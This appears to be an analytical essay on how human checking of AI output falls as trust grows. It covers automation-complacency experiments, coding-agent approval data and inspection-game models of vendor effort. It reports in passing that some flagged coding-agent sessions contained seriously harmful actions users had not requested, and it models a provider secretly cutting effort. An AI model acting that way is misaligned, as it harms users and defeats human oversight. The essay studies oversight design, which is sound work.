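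Moray and Inagaki also objected to the word "complacency". *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their view that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the system's design may be at fault. NASA's incident reporting system defined complacency in 1976 as resting on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state", but investigators cannot tell from a missed signal alone whether the assumption was unjustified. Hindsight makes this problem worse in accident investigations. Aerossurance reports that British rail investigators found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of the track-worker accidents and incidents they reviewed from 2005 onwards, and wonders whether the term was a convenient label.

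Most of the classic experiments do not meet Moray and Inagaki's test. In the 1992 experiment, the researchers measured detection without recording where people looked. They told participants to concentrate on the joystick and fuel tasks while supervising the automation, but did not say how much noticing a fault was worth compared with doing those tasks well. Participants should have glanced at the gauges every ten seconds if noticing a fault was worth more than 30 glances, and not at all if it was worth fewer than nine. Bailey and Scerbo's results are also based on detection. Experiments with a single failure fall furthest short, because even a perfect monitor may be looking elsewhere when it occurs.

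The 1992 results partly address this objection. The variable group noticed far more failures than the constant group but did no worse with the joystick or the fuel. The constant group therefore seems to have gained nothing on its other tasks by neglecting the gauges, although it may have saved some effort. Both groups also faced the same number of failures on average, so it is hard to see how such different detection rates could both have been optimal.

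One possible explanation is that glances were more useful to the variable group because they also showed whether the computer was in a good phase or a bad one. A person whose automation has constant reliability learns less from looking.

Another reply comes from an experiment that MITRE (2021), a non-profit research organisation, describes in a review. Forty undergraduates did the same three kinds of task over two 40-minute sessions. Those who scored as more complacent on a questionnaire about attitudes to automation did worse both at monitoring the automated system and at tracking, which they did by hand. If they had sensibly shifted their attention from the gauges to the joystick, their tracking should have been better. Complacency scores also correlated closely with proneness to boredom (0.60) and everyday lapses of attention (0.71). Perhaps the questionnaire mostly identified people who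 find it hard to concentrate on any task for long.

Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson applied the optimal-monitor test directly in 2004. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, they scored different ways of dividing attention by efficiency and found that the best pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. They then applied the model to data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than the others, but they improved over time. Bagheri and Jamieson consider this inconsistent with complacency, and it does count against the idea that a long run of good performance wears down people's vigilance. It does not rule out complacency, since these people's monitoring was still less efficient overall, but that inefficiency could also come from looking too often or at the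 wrong moments.

*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), by J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey, measured checking directly, which the cockpit experiments did not. An automated aid diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant, and 24 people could consult the plant's readings before accepting a diagnosis. The researchers compared the readings each person opened with the ones needed to verify the diagnosis. People opened fewer than that, and those who followed a false diagnosis tended to have checked least. The study treats complete verification as the ideal, but by the threshold formula, opening half the readings may be optimal if each takes time and the aid is rarely wrong.

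There is good evidence that people with other work to do miss the failures of steady automation, but much less evidence that they are wrong to watch it as little as they do. This distinction hardly matters for the developer's incentives, because customers who stop checking report equally few errors whether they stopped sensibly or carelessly. It matters more for remedies, because people who are responding sensibly to their payoffs need different payoffs, while people whose attention lapses against their own interest may welcome help in staying attentive.

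### From cockpit gauges to AI text and code

The clearest evidence of complacency comes from experiments in which people did several things at once under time pressure, with only ten seconds to catch a faulty gauge. A lawyer checking a brief can read it when she is ready and return to a doubtful paragraph as often as she likes. In this respect she is more like the people who only had to monitor, and who did it very well. But many users of AI are busier. A programmer who supervises several coding agents while writing something else has competing tasks and can easily miss what one of them did.

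Errors are harder to recognise in text than on a gauge. In the 1992 experiment, a fault on any of the four gauges always moved the pointer off centre, whereas any sentence in an AI-written report could be wrong in many different ways. *Flow-by-Flow* compares AI output with a thermometer. Someone reading a thermometer knows that the number is a temperature and can compare it with a standard, but a reader of AI text must first work out whether a passage is a fact, an inference or an opinion before she knows how to judge it.

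The simulator studies suggest that this makes monitoring worse. Bailey and Scerbo found poorer performance when the monitoring task was more demanding. In a companion experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of the three tasks at a time and afterwards asked people which irregularities they had noticed. They reported 50% of the slow drifts in tracking, 40% of the delayed responses to faulty gauges, and only 25% of the delays in switching off fuel pumps, which belonged to the most complicated task. (This tested memory as well as attention, since the questions came at the end of a block.)

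In a simulation reported in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), people watched for potential conflicts between aircraft with the help of two kinds of automation, the simpler of which highlighted the aircraft concerned. They were worse at noticing that the more advanced automation had failed when the highlighting failed too, which suggests that they relied on the highlighting to know where to look. If software highlights doubtful sentences to make errors easier to see, readers may likewise pay less attention to the unmarked ones.

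People are also more likely to overlook a failure when nothing draws their attention to it. In the 2019 experiment with several displays, they overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm prompts the person to look, and she can then see that nothing is wrong, whereas a miss gives her no reason to look. AI systems make both kinds of error. When a coding assistant reports a non-existent bug, the programmer looks at the line in question and may well discover the mistake, but nothing prompts her to look for a real security hole that the assistant overlooked. Some faulty code crashes or fails a test, but faulty text rarely gives such a sign. A false citation looks as normal on the page as the green light that stayed on in the 1992 experiment while the gauge was wrong. The gauge corrected itself after ten seconds, but a false citation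 stays wrong until someone fixes it.

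## Do people who use AI check less as it becomes more accurate?

People seem to check an AI system less as they come to trust it, and they put less effort into answers that the AI marks as near certain. The evidence is more mixed on whether they check less as a system's actual accuracy improves.

Users' trust in a tool can differ from its true accuracy. A lawyer may come to trust a tool that has not improved, or fail to notice when one has. The claim that users check less than their own stakes justify is a further one, since a lawyer who has nearly stopped checking may be right to do so. The feedback loop mainly needs the claim that users check less as true accuracy rises, which connects a better system to fewer caught errors.

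### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

In an early direct test, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI advice of varying quality. He starts from a simple model in which a recruiter must decide whether a candidate is good enough, and an AI score indicates which answer is more likely. She can rely on the score alone or make the effort to study the candidate, which always reveals the right answer. She studies the candidate only when the chance that the score points to the wrong answer is greater than the effort of studying, measured as a share of what a right decision is worth to her.

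The table works this out for a cost of 10% and candidates who are as likely to be good as not.

| AI alone is right | Candidates she decides on the score alone | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 51% | 1.6% |
| 94% | 80% | 1.1% |
| 97% | 90% | 0.7% |

In Dell'Acqua's model, the accuracy of the final decisions follows a U-shape as the AI improves. Decisions are perfect if the AI is useless, because the recruiter studies every candidate, or if the AI is perfect, because her input isn't needed. With any AI in between, some errors get through. Dell'Acqua notes that if the recruiter could still be wrong after studying a candidate, the curve would look more like a J, with a perfect AI giving better results than a useless one.

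For the experiment, he hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing platform and asked each to judge 44 job applications only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

He randomly assigned the recruiters to a "bad" AI that was right about 75% of the time, a "good" one that was right about 85% of the time, a perfect one or no AI. He told those with an AI how accurate it was and let them practise with it on eight applications, with feedback, before the 32 that counted. The results below exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. For each group with AI, the result is the average for the group without AI plus his estimate of that AI's effect.

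| | No AI | Bad AI | Good AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters spent about 11 seconds longer on each application with the less accurate AI than with the more accurate one, a large difference that is very unlikely to be chance. Since Dell'Acqua set the accuracy himself, this is evidence that people put in less effort when a system is more accurate. However, he also told recruiters how accurate the AI was, so the experiment can't show whether they would have noticed its accuracy on their own.

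Recruiters with the good AI took about as long as recruiters with no AI, so it is as fair to say that the bad AI made recruiters spend more time as that the good AI made them less attentive. A doubtful recommendation may give a recruiter one more thing to think about. The number of clicks, which shows how much of each application recruiters opened, hardly differed between the groups.

The result for accuracy is much weaker. Recruiters with the bad AI were one percentage point more accurate, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also scored decisions on a ten-point scale that accounted for the recruiter's confidence. On that scale, recruiters with the bad AI scored higher, 7.37 to 7.16 (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

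Later accounts are less cautious. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking". It also says that people with the bad AI learned its weaknesses and improved, but their lead over the group without AI was about three points in both halves of the task.

### How the recruiters compared with the AI alone

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, compared the recruiters' accuracy with what the AI would have achieved alone. The bad AI alone would have been right about 75% of the time, the same as the recruiters who used it. The good AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, but the recruiters who used it were right only 74% of the time, so they would have gained 11 points by accepting every recommendation. Collins concludes that for simple predictions like this, it would be better to remove the recruiters than to get them to pay more attention.

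The recruiters' own error rate also undermines the model as an explanation of the results. In the model, a recruiter who studies a candidate is never wrong, so effort corrects the AI's errors. The real recruiters were wrong 28% of the time when they worked alone, more often than even the bad AI.

Collins also objects to the wording of the instructions. Dell'Acqua told one group that the AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the other that it had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". He also described his satisfaction with the two systems differently. Any of these phrases could have changed how people behaved. Collins suspects the numbers 75% and 85% had no effect by themselves, and he doubts the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about time and effort. If he is right about the wording, the experiment is better evidence about trust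 than about accuracy.

The table's figure of 53% for agreement with the bad AI is also hard to explain. A recruiter who ignored the bad AI and was right 72% of the time would still agree with it about 61% of the time, assuming the recruiter's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's. Either recruiters deliberately disagreed with the AI or the figure measures something narrower than agreement.

### Less effort, but too little weight on the AI

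A larger experiment found that people make less effort when the AI is confident, yet give too little weight to what it tells them. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, last revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky paid 1,501 people to judge whether each of 30 factual statements was true. Participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the statements marked as 80% likely were true. Participants could also search the web. Each right answer earned them 35 cents and improved their chances in a $20 lottery.

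People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. Part of this difference could be because statements that are easy for an AI are also easy for people. The researchers therefore ran a second round with about 2,000 other people, in which the AI's assessment was sometimes hidden. Showing the assessment cut the average time from about 48 seconds to 45, and the share of statements for which people reported using an outside source from 69% to 63%. It saved about seven seconds when the AI put the chance of truth above 75%, but only one second when the AI put it between 25% and 75%.

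This finding matches the threshold formula's prediction, but it shows people responding to the confidence stated in each case, not to a system that improves over several years and may not display its error rate.

In the first round, participants were right 73.5% of the time, about as often as the AI alone (73.3%). They did better than the AI when its prediction was uncertain, getting 62% right where it gave even odds. When the AI put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it.

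The main reason was overconfidence. Of the statements that people declared definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people would have gained 1.7 percentage points if they had weighed their own evidence properly, but only 0.1 if they had given the AI's assessment the right weight. An earlier study found the opposite pattern in professional radiologists, who judged their own evidence well but distrusted the AI.

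People can check less because of the AI and still give its judgment too little weight, because they decide how hard to search before they interpret what they find. Suppose a statement is as likely to be true as false, and the AI then gives it an 80% chance of being true. A participant feels reassured and searches for 30 seconds instead of 50. She finds a page that seems to contradict the statement. Findings from such a hurried search are right 70% of the time, so the statement is still more likely to be true than not (about 63%). But she thinks her findings are right 90% of the time, so she wrongly overrules the AI and concludes that the statement is about 69% likely to be false.

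The checking threshold ignores this kind of mistake, because it assumes that a check never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Let *f* be the chance that a user overrules a correct output after checking it. Checking then improves accuracy only if

*pm* > (1 − *p*)*f*,

where *p* is the error rate and *m* the catch rate, as before. A recruiter who is right 72% of the time and always goes with her own view catches 72% of the AI's errors and overrules 28% of its correct recommendations. With the good AI, she fixes errors in about 11% of cases and introduces them in about 24%.

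As the error rate falls, a checker has to get better at telling wrong outputs from right ones to avoid introducing more errors than she fixes. At an error rate of 1%, she must be more than 99 times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a right one. A lawyer looking up citations can probably manage that, because she will rarely mistake a real case for one that doesn't exist, but a recruiter relying on her impression of an application can't.

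Agarwal and colleagues expect better AI to widen the accuracy gap between AI alone and people who use it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, got 86.4% of statements right with web access. They predict that people who see its assessments would get 83.0% right, assuming that people respond to these assessments as participants did to GPT-4o's.

### Doctors who follow bad advice and ignore good advice

Experiments in medicine have found both too much reliance on AI and too little. The clearest example in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, is a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the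 suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

The run of correct suggestions resembles the long quiet periods in the cockpit experiments, but every reader had the same run, so the study can't show how much it mattered. The researchers also didn't vary the system's accuracy. Their results show how readily doctors accept a wrong suggestion, and so how uncaught errors do harm, but not whether doctors would check less if the system were more accurate.

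*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, which is consistent with the threshold formula. It also cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice made participants less accurate than they were without it.

In a 2024 randomised trial, however, doctors seem to have made too little use of good advice. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, half with a language model and half with only the usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors with the model spent 519 seconds on each case and the others 565, a difference that could be due to chance. In another trial, on treatment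 decisions, the model did help doctors, but *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* reports that they still did no better than the model alone.

The finding that people follow wrong AI suggestions is compatible with the finding that they leave good advice unused. In Dratsch's study, the AI gave the radiologist a specific answer. In the 2024 trial, the doctors decided what to ask the model and how to use its replies, so they could easily have missed its best ideas.

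### What users of coding agents do

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. By default, it required the user to approve each action, but users could turn this check off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's own data from a study the company published in February 2026. New users let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

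This fits the idea that people check less as their trust grows, but it has other explanations. The users who reached 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, and they may have been more trusting from the start. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, adds that some users may have needed time to adjust the default settings to their preferences.

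Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new users, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5%. Anthropic suggests that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and intervene when something goes wrong. This is closer to checking less often, as the user does in Zhou and colleagues' model, than to not checking at all.

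Better models do not seem to explain the whole change. Among the longest runs, Claude Code's working time before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, another repost, reports that the increase was smooth across model releases. If users had responded quickly to each improvement in accuracy, we would expect a jump with each new model. The steady rise looks more like users gaining trust through use, although they might also need weeks to discover how good a new model is.

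Anthropic released more company data in August 2026, when it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) states that users approved 97% of the agent's requests to take an action. This does not prove that they had stopped reading, because careful users would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless and useful. Users also rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they were clearly willing to object to a whole plan.

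An experiment in the same post is more telling. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in an artificial coding environment. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The fall from 17% to 5% is the same kind of decline that Bailey and Scerbo saw as people gained experience with reliable automation. The agent did not become more accurate between the tenth request and the fiftieth. The testers may have grown more trusting or just tired of clicking.

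People have begun to review more of the finished code that AI agents write, however. Programmers usually submit a change to a shared project as a *pull request*, which someone can review before accepting it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects accepted more than half of the pull requests from AI agents without review early in the period it covers, which includes May 2025, but only about 12% by February 2026. The rate for human pull requests stayed at about 14%. Coding agents almost certainly became more accurate over those months, so on this measure people checked more as accuracy rose.

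Perhaps projects were giving agents more important work, where mistakes matter more. Among projects that accept some changes without review, 69% of agents' tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes, so people seem to review riskier changes more often.

However, a pull request can count as reviewed without a person having looked at it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 71% of agents' pull requests received a review, but in 58% of those cases the only reviewers were other AI agents. Humans left a recorded review on about 30% of all the agents' pull requests, though some people will also have read the code without commenting. About a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent. A rise in the share of pull requests that get reviewed could therefore hide a fall in human checking.

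Surveys can reach other kinds of user, but they rely on what people say they do or would do. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people briefly tried an AI system for reviewing academic literature, and 22 of them (35%) then reported that they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking. These answers describe intentions, and none of the participants had a real review at stake.

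Self-reports of checking can also differ from recorded behaviour. In the first round of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, people reported using an outside source for 64% of statements but clicked the search link beside each one for only 36%. They could have searched in another window, so the gap does not prove that they exaggerated.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared tools that help people verify AI answers. Showing the relevant passages, or an explanation from a language model, made checking faster without making it less accurate overall. For longer answers such as lists and summaries, people's judgments were somewhat less accurate than when they had the full document. The authors suggest that people may accept the easy answer when it is hard to check, and that higher trust could then make them less critical. This is their interpretation, as the experiment did not follow anyone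 long enough to observe such a cycle.

### Do users check less than their own stakes justify?

The experiments with the clearest payoffs suggest that people sometimes check too much. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the highest accuracy possible from combining the AI's assessment with the participants' judgments. When the AI was confident, the best combination was about as accurate as the AI alone, so the participants' searches in those cases took time and added almost nothing to accuracy. The recruiters with the good AI would also have earned larger bonuses for less work if they had accepted every recommendation.

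The testers who approved dangerous commands had little to lose, which may explain why they look careless by comparison. They worked in an artificial environment, where reading every request carefully would have taken time without protecting anything of their own.

A programmer working on her own project has more at stake. Suppose (the figures are invented) that she values her time at $60 an hour, takes ten seconds to read a request, catches 80% of dangerous commands and would lose $500 if one went through. Reading a request then costs her about 17 cents, which is worthwhile if more than one command in 2,400 is dangerous. If she catches only 13.6% of them, like the testers, the threshold rises to about one in 400. Approving requests without reading them could be sensible at either catch rate, depending on how often the agent proposes a dangerous command.

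Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. This is not an estimate of the error rate in ordinary use, because flagged sessions are not typical and another AI model did the grading. If the programmer works for someone else, her employer may bear much of the $500 loss, just as the client bore most of the harm from the tax preparer's errors.

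## What happens when the developer's effort depends on being checked?

In the simplest model, the developer works only to avoid complaints. Users check just often enough to make the developer's effort worthwhile, and the developer makes just enough effort to keep the average error rate at the users' checking threshold, the rate above which checking is worthwhile. A bigger penalty for errors reduces checking but doesn't change the error rate. Laboratory experiments with people in similar roles only partly support these predictions.

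The tax preparer from the earlier example still has $8 checks, an 80% catch rate, a $1,000 stake and a threshold of 1% (the numbers are still invented for illustration). Her AI system comes from a vendor that serves many preparers like her. On each return, the vendor can spend an extra $3 on effort, which lowers the chance of an error from 5% to 0.5%. The preparer can't see whether the vendor has done so. Each error she catches costs the vendor $200 in future business, while an error she misses costs it nothing because the example leaves out liability.

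This kind of effort is easy to fake. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI provider can cut costs by secretly using a cheaper model. Customers can't see the computation they are billed for, and earlier work cited in the paper found such a switch hard to detect from the answers alone. A provider could make this choice separately for each request, as the vendor does here.

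### How the vendor and the preparers respond to each other

Suppose no preparer checks. The vendor then skips the effort, which saves it $3 a return, and 5% of returns contain an error. A check costs $8 and prevents $40 of losses on average, so every preparer wants to check. But if they all check, effort costs the vendor $3 a return and saves it $7.20 in penalties, so the vendor makes the effort every time. The error rate falls to 0.5%, a check prevents only $4 of losses on average, and the preparers stop checking.

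So there is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side varies its behaviour in proportions that leave the other with nothing to gain by changing, but none in which each side always does the same thing.

Write *x* for the share of returns that preparers check, *c* for the cost of effort, *D* for the penalty for a caught error, *p*₀ for the error rate without effort and *p*₁ for the error rate with it. Effort prevents an error with probability *p*₀ − *p*₁, and preparers would have caught a share *xm* of those errors. Effort therefore saves the vendor *xm*(*p*₀ − *p*₁)*D* on average. The vendor is indifferent when this equals *c*, which gives

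*x* = *c* / [(*p*₀ − *p*₁)*mD*].

Here that is 3/7.2, so preparers check about 42% of returns.

The preparers are indifferent between checking and not checking when the average error rate equals their threshold, *p** = *k*/(*mL*), which is 1%. To produce that average, the vendor has to make the effort on a share (*p*₀ − *p**)/(*p*₀ − *p*₁) of returns, which is about 89%. Preparers catch a third of the errors (80% of 42%), so 0.67% of returns contain an uncaught error.

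A checking rate of 42% can arise without anyone deciding at random whether to check. Perhaps 42 in every 100 preparers check everything and the rest check nothing, or perhaps each preparer checks when she has time.

In these formulas, each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs rather than its own. The share of returns that preparers check depends on the vendor's costs and penalties, not on what a check costs the preparers. The average error rate depends on the preparers' costs and stakes, so it doesn't change with what effort costs the vendor or how much the vendor loses when preparers catch an error.

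The equilibrium is also wasteful. It costs a preparer $10 per return on average and the vendor $3.33. If the vendor always made the effort and preparers never checked, those costs would fall to $5 and $3. But the vendor could then skip the effort and save $3 without anyone noticing.

### Changing one number at a time

Each row after the first changes only one of the starting values. The last column is the average loss to the preparer's client, who loses $2,000 when an error goes uncaught.

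| | Checking | Effort | Error rate | Uncaught errors | Preparer's cost | Client's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 42% | 89% | 1% | 0.67% | $10.00 | $13.33 |
| Effort costs $1.50 | 21% | 89% | 1% | 0.83% | $10.00 | $16.67 |
| Penalty is $400 | 21% | 89% | 1% | 0.83% | $10.00 | $16.67 |
| A check costs $6 | 42% | 94% | 0.75% | 0.50% | $7.50 | $10.00 |
| Error rate without effort is 0.9% | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.9% | $9.00 | $18.00 |

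In this model, halving the vendor's cost of effort halves checking, and so does doubling the penalty. With either change, the vendor needs less pressure to make the effort, so preparers can check less before it stops. The error rate stays at 1% rather than falling, and more of the errors get through.

The preparer is no worse off, because she saves as much on checks as she loses to the extra errors. Doubling the penalty doesn't hurt the vendor either, since it faces twice the penalty half as often. The client, who makes none of these decisions, loses $3.33 more per return.

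Making checks cheaper works better. At $6 a check, the threshold falls to 0.75%, and the vendor has to make the effort more often to keep preparers indifferent between checking and not checking. Preparers check as often as before, but they miss fewer errors because there are fewer to catch. A higher catch rate also helps. If preparers caught 90% of the errors in the returns they checked, instead of 80%, they would check only 37% of returns and still catch a third of all errors, but the error rate would fall to 0.89% and the rate of uncaught errors to 0.59%.

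In the last row, the vendor's technology has improved so much that even its careless output is below the threshold. Nobody checks, so the vendor gains nothing from effort and makes none. The preparer is $1 better off than at the start, but the client is worse off. The effort would still be worth making, since it would cost $3 and save the preparer $4, before counting the client's losses. A larger penalty can't get the vendor to make the effort, because the vendor pays no penalty when nobody checks.

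### When everyone checks, or nobody does

The mixed equilibrium exists only if the threshold lies between the two error rates and effort costs less than it would save the vendor if preparers checked everything. Otherwise, each side settles on one choice.

| Situation | What happens | Example | Error rate | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p*₀ is below *p** | no checking, no effort | *p*₀ = 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
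| *p*₁ is below *p**, *p*₀ is above it, and *c* is less than (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*mD* | some checking, some effort | starting values | 1% | 0.67% |
| *p*₁ is above *p**, and *c* is less than (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*mD* | constant checking, constant effort | *L* = $4,000 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| *p*₀ is above *p**, and *c* is more than (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*mD* | constant checking, no effort | *c* = $8 | 5% | 1% |

With a stake of $4,000, the threshold is 0.25%, so even the vendor's best work is worth checking. The vendor knows someone will check every return, so it makes the effort every time. But if effort costs $8 a return, the vendor would rather pay the penalties, and the preparers have to find the errors themselves.

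These regions matter because a technology that keeps improving can pass through several of them. Suppose the vendor's careless output steadily improves while its careful output stays at 0.5%.

| Error rate without effort | Checking | Effort | Average error rate | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42% | 89% | 1% | 0.67% |
| 3% | 75% | 80% | 1% | 0.40% |
| 2% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 0.40% |
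| 1.1% | 100% | 0% | 1.1% | 0.22% |
| 0.9% | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.90% |

Checking goes up at first. As careless output improves, effort prevents fewer errors, so the vendor needs closer watching before it will pay for any. Once the careless error rate drops below about 2.4%, even constant checking can't make effort pay, and the vendor gives up on it. Preparers go on checking everything until the error rate reaches 1%, when they all stop at once. (The pattern is much the same if effort always removes nine errors in ten, except that the vendor gives up at about 2.1%.)

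So the model does not predict that people check steadily less as AI improves, even though each preparer follows the same threshold rule as before. I don't expect the rise from 42% to 75% in practice, because preparers would have to respond to a change in the vendor's incentives that they can't observe directly. The sudden stop at the threshold is more believable, at least for a single preparer.

The effect also depends on which part of the technology improves. If the error rate of careful output falls from 0.5% to 0.1%, the average error rate stays at 1%, because the vendor makes the effort on 82% of returns instead of 89%.

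### The paradox of penalties

The political scientist George Tsebelis made the same argument about crime. In Gary Becker's 1968 economic model of crime, a would-be offender weighs the gain from an offence against the penalty and the chance of getting caught, so a heavier penalty reduces crime. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, objected that this treats the chance of getting caught as independent of what people do, like the chance of rain, whereas police have less reason to patrol a road where nobody speeds. He called the mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who acted as if he were alone until he found a footprint.

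In Tsebelis's game, drivers prefer to speed when no police are about, and the police prefer to enforce the law only when drivers break it. The only equilibrium is mixed. In that equilibrium, a higher fine doesn't change how often drivers speed, but it reduces how often the police enforce the law. This is the *paradox of penalties*. Tsebelis accepted that a higher fine would reduce speeding in the short run, but he expected the police to notice and enforce the law less often, after which speeding would rise again.

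He reached the same conclusion about rewarding people for obeying the law. In the tax example, such a reward is like making effort cheaper for the vendor, which halves checking and leaves the error rate at 1%.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply this game to the training of AI models. One model, the solver, produces answers, and another, the auditor, decides which ones to have examined more closely. In equilibrium, the audit rate is the solver's gain from a bad answer divided by the reward it forfeits when an audit exposes one. Raising that penalty therefore reduces auditing. The researchers respond by adjusting both models' rewards during training, and they report up to 52% fewer hallucinations on programming benchmarks. A company can't choose its customers' payoffs the way the researchers set the auditor's rewards.

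In their game, the auditor also incurs a penalty for false alarms, which the tax example left out. Suppose checking a correct return leads to $4 of needless corrections on average. The preparer's threshold then rises from 1% to about 1.5%, and the equilibrium error rate rises with it.

Tsebelis (1990) gave the best-known version of the claim about crime, that harsher penalties have no effect on criminal behaviour in equilibrium "under a wide variety of conditions". His claim set off a long argument, but Weissing and Ostrom (1991) wrote in *Crime and Punishment* that his case for using game theory had survived the commentaries. The dispute was more about how widely his result about penalties applies.

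Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) showed in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* that the result fails if the policy-maker moves first. They also found that when both sides move at once, the result holds only if the changes in payoffs are sufficiently small and the available policies are discrete, such as "inspect" or "don't inspect".

The tax example shows why the size of the change matters. With an $80 penalty, effort isn't worthwhile even when preparers check everything, so the error rate is 5% and uncaught errors are 1%. At $90, effort can be worthwhile. The error rate falls to 1%, uncaught errors fall to 0.26%, and the preparer's cost drops from $18 to $10. Raising the penalty further increases uncaught errors, to 0.67% at $200 and 0.83% at $400, so the best penalty for the client is one just large enough to make effort worthwhile.

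The point about discrete choices seems more important to me, because most real checking is a matter of degree. In the earlier model of partial checking, a user catches 25% of errors when the error rate is 1%, and a proportionally smaller share as the rate falls. Suppose that reaching an error rate of *p* costs the developer $0.005/*p* per task, which is 50 cents for 1% and a dollar for 0.5%. With a penalty of $200, the error rate settles at 1%, and 0.75% of tasks have uncaught errors. With a penalty of $400, the error rate falls to 0.79%, users catch 20% of errors, and the share of tasks with uncaught errors falls to 0.64%.

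Users still offset part of the benefit by checking less. If they had kept catching 25% of errors, doubling the penalty would have cut the error rate to 0.71%. But a bigger penalty now makes the output more accurate and lets fewer errors through. The full paradox depends on all users switching between checking and not checking at exactly the same error rate.

*Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), a paper on tax evasion, calls Tsebelis's result misleading because the two sides' payoffs are not independent. A refund also links the two sides' payoffs. If the vendor pays the $200 penalty to the preparer, finding an error is worth $1,200 to her instead of $1,000, and her threshold falls to 0.83%. Doubling the refund lowers the threshold to 0.71%, so the vendor's output becomes more accurate. Uncaught errors still rise slightly, from 0.56% to 0.60%, because preparers check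 half as often.

Tsebelis (1993) defended the result in *Penalty and Crime* with two richer models, one in which both sides have incomplete information and one in which they have more than two options. In both, penalties changed the behaviour of the police but not the amount of crime. These models show that the paradox isn't limited to the simple two-by-two game, but they don't rescue the result for cases where users can check a little more or a little less.

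### What people do in the laboratory

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play an inspection game at the University of Leipzig. Half could steal from one another, and the other half were inspectors. A thief gained 5 points from each theft, and the victim lost 10. An inspector lost 5 points for each inspection but gained 10 if it exposed a theft. The penalty for a caught thief was 6 points for 15 rounds and 25 points for another 15, and about half the participants had the high penalty first.

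The equilibrium formulas predicted that people would steal half the time regardless of the penalty, and that inspections would fall from 83% with the low penalty to 20% with the high one.

Both theft and inspection fell. In an early analysis presented in the slides *Crime and Punishment. Experimental Evidence on the Inspection Game*, Rauhut (2006) estimated that the high penalty reduced theft by 21 percentage points and inspection by 15. The predicted reductions were 0 and 63 points. Inspectors checked less, as Tsebelis expected, but the drop was much too small to cancel the penalty's effect on theft. Potential thieves had good reason to steal less because inspections were still more common than needed to deter theft at the high penalty.

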